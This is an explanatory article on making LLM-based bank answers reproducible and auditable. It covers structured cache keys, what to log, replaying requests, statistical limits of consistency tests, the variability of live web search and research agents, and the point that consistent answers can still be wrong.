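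A third design converts each question into a structured key. For the bank this might be "late fee, refund deadline, Premier". *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) tested such keys on questions about business data. In 1,395 controlled queries, the cache never returned a result for a different key. But a language model had to write the keys, and on 63 deliberately ambiguous questions, where it might confuse net revenue with gross revenue, for example, it wrote the right key only 44% of the time. Extra checks cut the wrong keys from 30 to 9 but rejected more than half of the questions. Structured keys therefore shift the risk of error from matching questions to interpreting them.

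### What to record

If the bank can't regenerate an old answer, it should at least be able to explain it. For each answer, a useful log would contain:

- the question exactly as the customer sent it, with the time and any account details that the program added;
- the question's embedding, the version of the index, and the identifiers and scores of the retrieved passages and of the first few that missed the cutoff;
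- the complete prompt;
- the model's name and version, a hash of the weights if the bank has them, the sampler settings and seed, the software versions and the type of GPU;
- the model's raw output, and the text that the customer finally saw.

Five passages of 512 tokens make a prompt of roughly 10 kilobytes, so a million complete prompts would take up about 10 gigabytes. Keeping the full text therefore takes little space, and it protects the bank if someone later edits the documents. In their tests on company filings, Khatchadourian and Franco similarly record the version of the collection and the origin of each snippet so that an auditor can trace an answer months later.

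Suppose a Premier customer complains about being told that the deadline had passed. If passage 3 is missing from the logged prompt, the retriever failed. If it is there, the generator failed to use it. The bank can also rerun the request and compare each stage with the log. The first stage that differs is where the variation began.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes that auditors routinely sample past decisions, replay them, and report how often the results match and why any differ. Explaining a difference requires the model version and configuration, since otherwise auditors can't tell whether the model or a document changed.

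A bank can also replay a request without running the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that records every response from the model and from outside tools. During a replay, the program hashes each request it is about to send and, if the hash matches a recorded request, uses the recorded response. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), this is sure to work if the code and settings are fixed, the program itself (though not necessarily the model) is deterministic, the log captures every outside input, and the program checks that each recorded response belongs to the request at that point.

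A successful replay of this kind proves that the rest of the program still turns the same model outputs into the same result. It can't show whether the model would write the same answer today.

Logs that omit details can prevent later checks. In Khatchadourian's agent tests, the test program rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision had changed between runs and left out what the tools had returned, so he couldn't use those logs to check whether the evidence supported the decisions. When the program found no valid decision in the model's text, it entered the last option on the list, which was "investigate" for compliance alerts. The logs don't mark these cases, so some of Qwen2.5-7B's very consistent "investigate" decisions may have come from the test program. Keeping the raw output would have shown whether any did.

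### Testing a claim of consistency

Suppose a vendor shows the bank 16 identical answers to the same question. If each run has a probability p of deviating, the chance that none of n runs deviates is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the test rules out any p for which this chance is below 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Identical runs | Deviation rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 16 | Above 17% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
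| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

A quick approximation is 3/n. (Khatchadourian and Franco's interval for 16 runs allows a slightly higher rate, 19.4%, because they use a different formula.)

Running one question 300 times measures only how consistent the answers to that question are. Another question may have two possible openings to its answer that are almost equally likely. To estimate how often customers would get different answers to the same question, the bank can draw 300 questions at random from its logs and ask each one twice. If no pair disagrees, the average disagreement rate across such questions is at most about 1%, though a few rare questions could still be very unstable.

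The calculation also assumes that the test samples the conditions that customers meet, and a convenient test usually doesn't:

- On an idle server at night, the server computes each request alone. A server whose rounding depends on the batch could pass all 300 runs and fail at noon.
- If the tester sends the same question 300 times in a row, the server may compute the prompt from scratch once and reuse the stored results 299 times. The test then says almost nothing about the first customer of the day.
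- A test that lasts an hour can't detect the nightly index rebuild or a provider's update. With a hosted model, the time of day also affects the load and possibly which machine handles the request, and the bank can see neither.

The bank should therefore ask each question once on a quiet server with an empty cache, and again at peak time with a full cache, on a different replica and after an index rebuild. It also has to check that these conditions occurred. When Qin and colleagues tested whether cached results changed the logits, they used the server's count of cache hits to confirm that the server had reused cached results.

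One mismatch disproves a guarantee. Once the bank believes it has fixed everything in the first table, the test is meant to find any row that can still change.

### Live web search

Nobody can freeze the documents when a system searches the live web. *DR Tulu* (2025), which introduces an open research model, sent 100 queries to Google twice. When the two searches were almost simultaneous, the top ten results had 7.67 entries in common on average, and 5.64 were in the same position. For searches a week apart, the averages were 6.01 and 2.93. More than half of the change over a week therefore appeared almost immediately, so repeating a search quickly doesn't guarantee the same results.

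The system may send different search queries for the same question. According to Google's documentation, quoted in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), Google's AI search features may use "query fan-out", which splits a question into several related searches. The user doesn't see these searches or how they change.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) report the largest test of the resulting answers in *Ask Again*. In July 2026 they sent 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times from each of two countries, and collected 60,000 responses. Two answers to the same question on the same engine put a different item first 32% of the time. The complete text matched in at most 0.062% of pairs.

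Repeats of a question usually came within minutes of each other, and answers further apart in time were no less similar, so changes to the web explain little of the variation. Differences in the visible searches and sources also explain little, since ChatGPT's lists still differed when it used the same query and cited the same websites. The study can't separate the effects of retrieval from those of generation or of experiments by the provider. Many of the questions were open-ended, so two different lists could both be good answers. Lists for objective questions were clearly more stable than those for subjective ones.

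Reports from research agents, which run many searches and write several pages, vary much more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research the same cybersecurity question ten times on one day in April 2026. The reports cited a median of 79 web addresses each, and two reports typically had one or two addresses in common.

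The table puts these results beside those of *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), which repeated identical queries on three search engines and compared the websites they cited.

| System | What the overlap measures | Jaccard overlap between two runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity | Items listed in the answer | 0.57–0.63 | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues |
| Perplexity | Websites cited | about 0.50 | *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |
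| SearchGPT | Websites cited | about 0.40 | *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |
| Gemini | Websites cited | about 0.30 | *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |
| Google Deep Research | Organisations, products and other names | 0.12 | Pykälä and Kaski |
| Google Deep Research | Exact web addresses cited | just over 0.01 | Pykälä and Kaski |

The last figure is the strictest measure, because two different pages can support the same claim, and it comes from a single question. Results can vary greatly by question. According to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), when researchers asked Asta, Ai2's AI research assistant, the same questions twice, the second report repeated 21 of 22 references for one question and 13 of 38 for another.

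### Agents that choose their own steps

An agent decides what to search for, reads the results and decides what to do next, so an early difference affects everything that follows. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, measured this with a search service designed to return the same results for the same query. They ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions, using greedy decoding except at one step, where they raised the temperature to 0.5. On average, two runs gave different answers 51% of the time when the randomness was in the first step, 37% when it was in the second and 32% when it was in the third. Numerical variation on the server may account for part of each figure, so the decline is more informative than the individual percentages.

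They then tried to reduce the variation in a hosted model, where setting the temperature to zero would not have been enough. The agent had to write its notes and conclusions in a fixed format, and in the early steps it kept only searches that several independent attempts had all proposed. Disagreement between final answers fell from 62% to 38%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%, though the test had only 20 questions. The paper's headline reduction of 22% is the 0.22-point drop in its average variation score, from 0.69 to 0.47, which is about a third in relative terms.

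More capable models have not solved the problem either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. In one set of tasks, the agents handled customer service requests and could issue refunds. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)², so four successes out of five give 0.36. Scores were low for all 15 models, and the newest were not reliably better. The agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) also found that agents' results varied between runs at temperature zero.

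A bank should therefore keep live search and agents out of any part of its service that needs repeatable answers. If it relies on outside pages, such as a regulator's rules, it can copy them into its own collection on a schedule and use ordinary retrieval instead of live search. If it uses an agent, it can log every search and the full text of every result, and replay them.

### The same wrong answer

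If a bank meets every condition in the first table, its system repeats its mistakes exactly. If a document with the old 60-day deadline is in the frozen copy, every customer who asks the same question may get the same outdated answer. Freezing can make this worse, because the longer the bank keeps a version, the more of it goes out of date.

Consistency tests can't detect such errors. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure, an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score. Khatchadourian and Franco write that "Determinism controls randomness, not truthfulness". Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that, when asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in all 200 of their answers, while Perplexity listed the same three other sports in all 100 of its answers. All of these may be reasonable choices, but 100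 identical answers from one engine don't show whether its list is right.

The bank needs a separate test for correctness, in which staff compare a sample of answers with the current documents. When they find an error, they have to correct the source and publish a new version of the collection. This deliberately breaks the guarantee for every question the correction affects.
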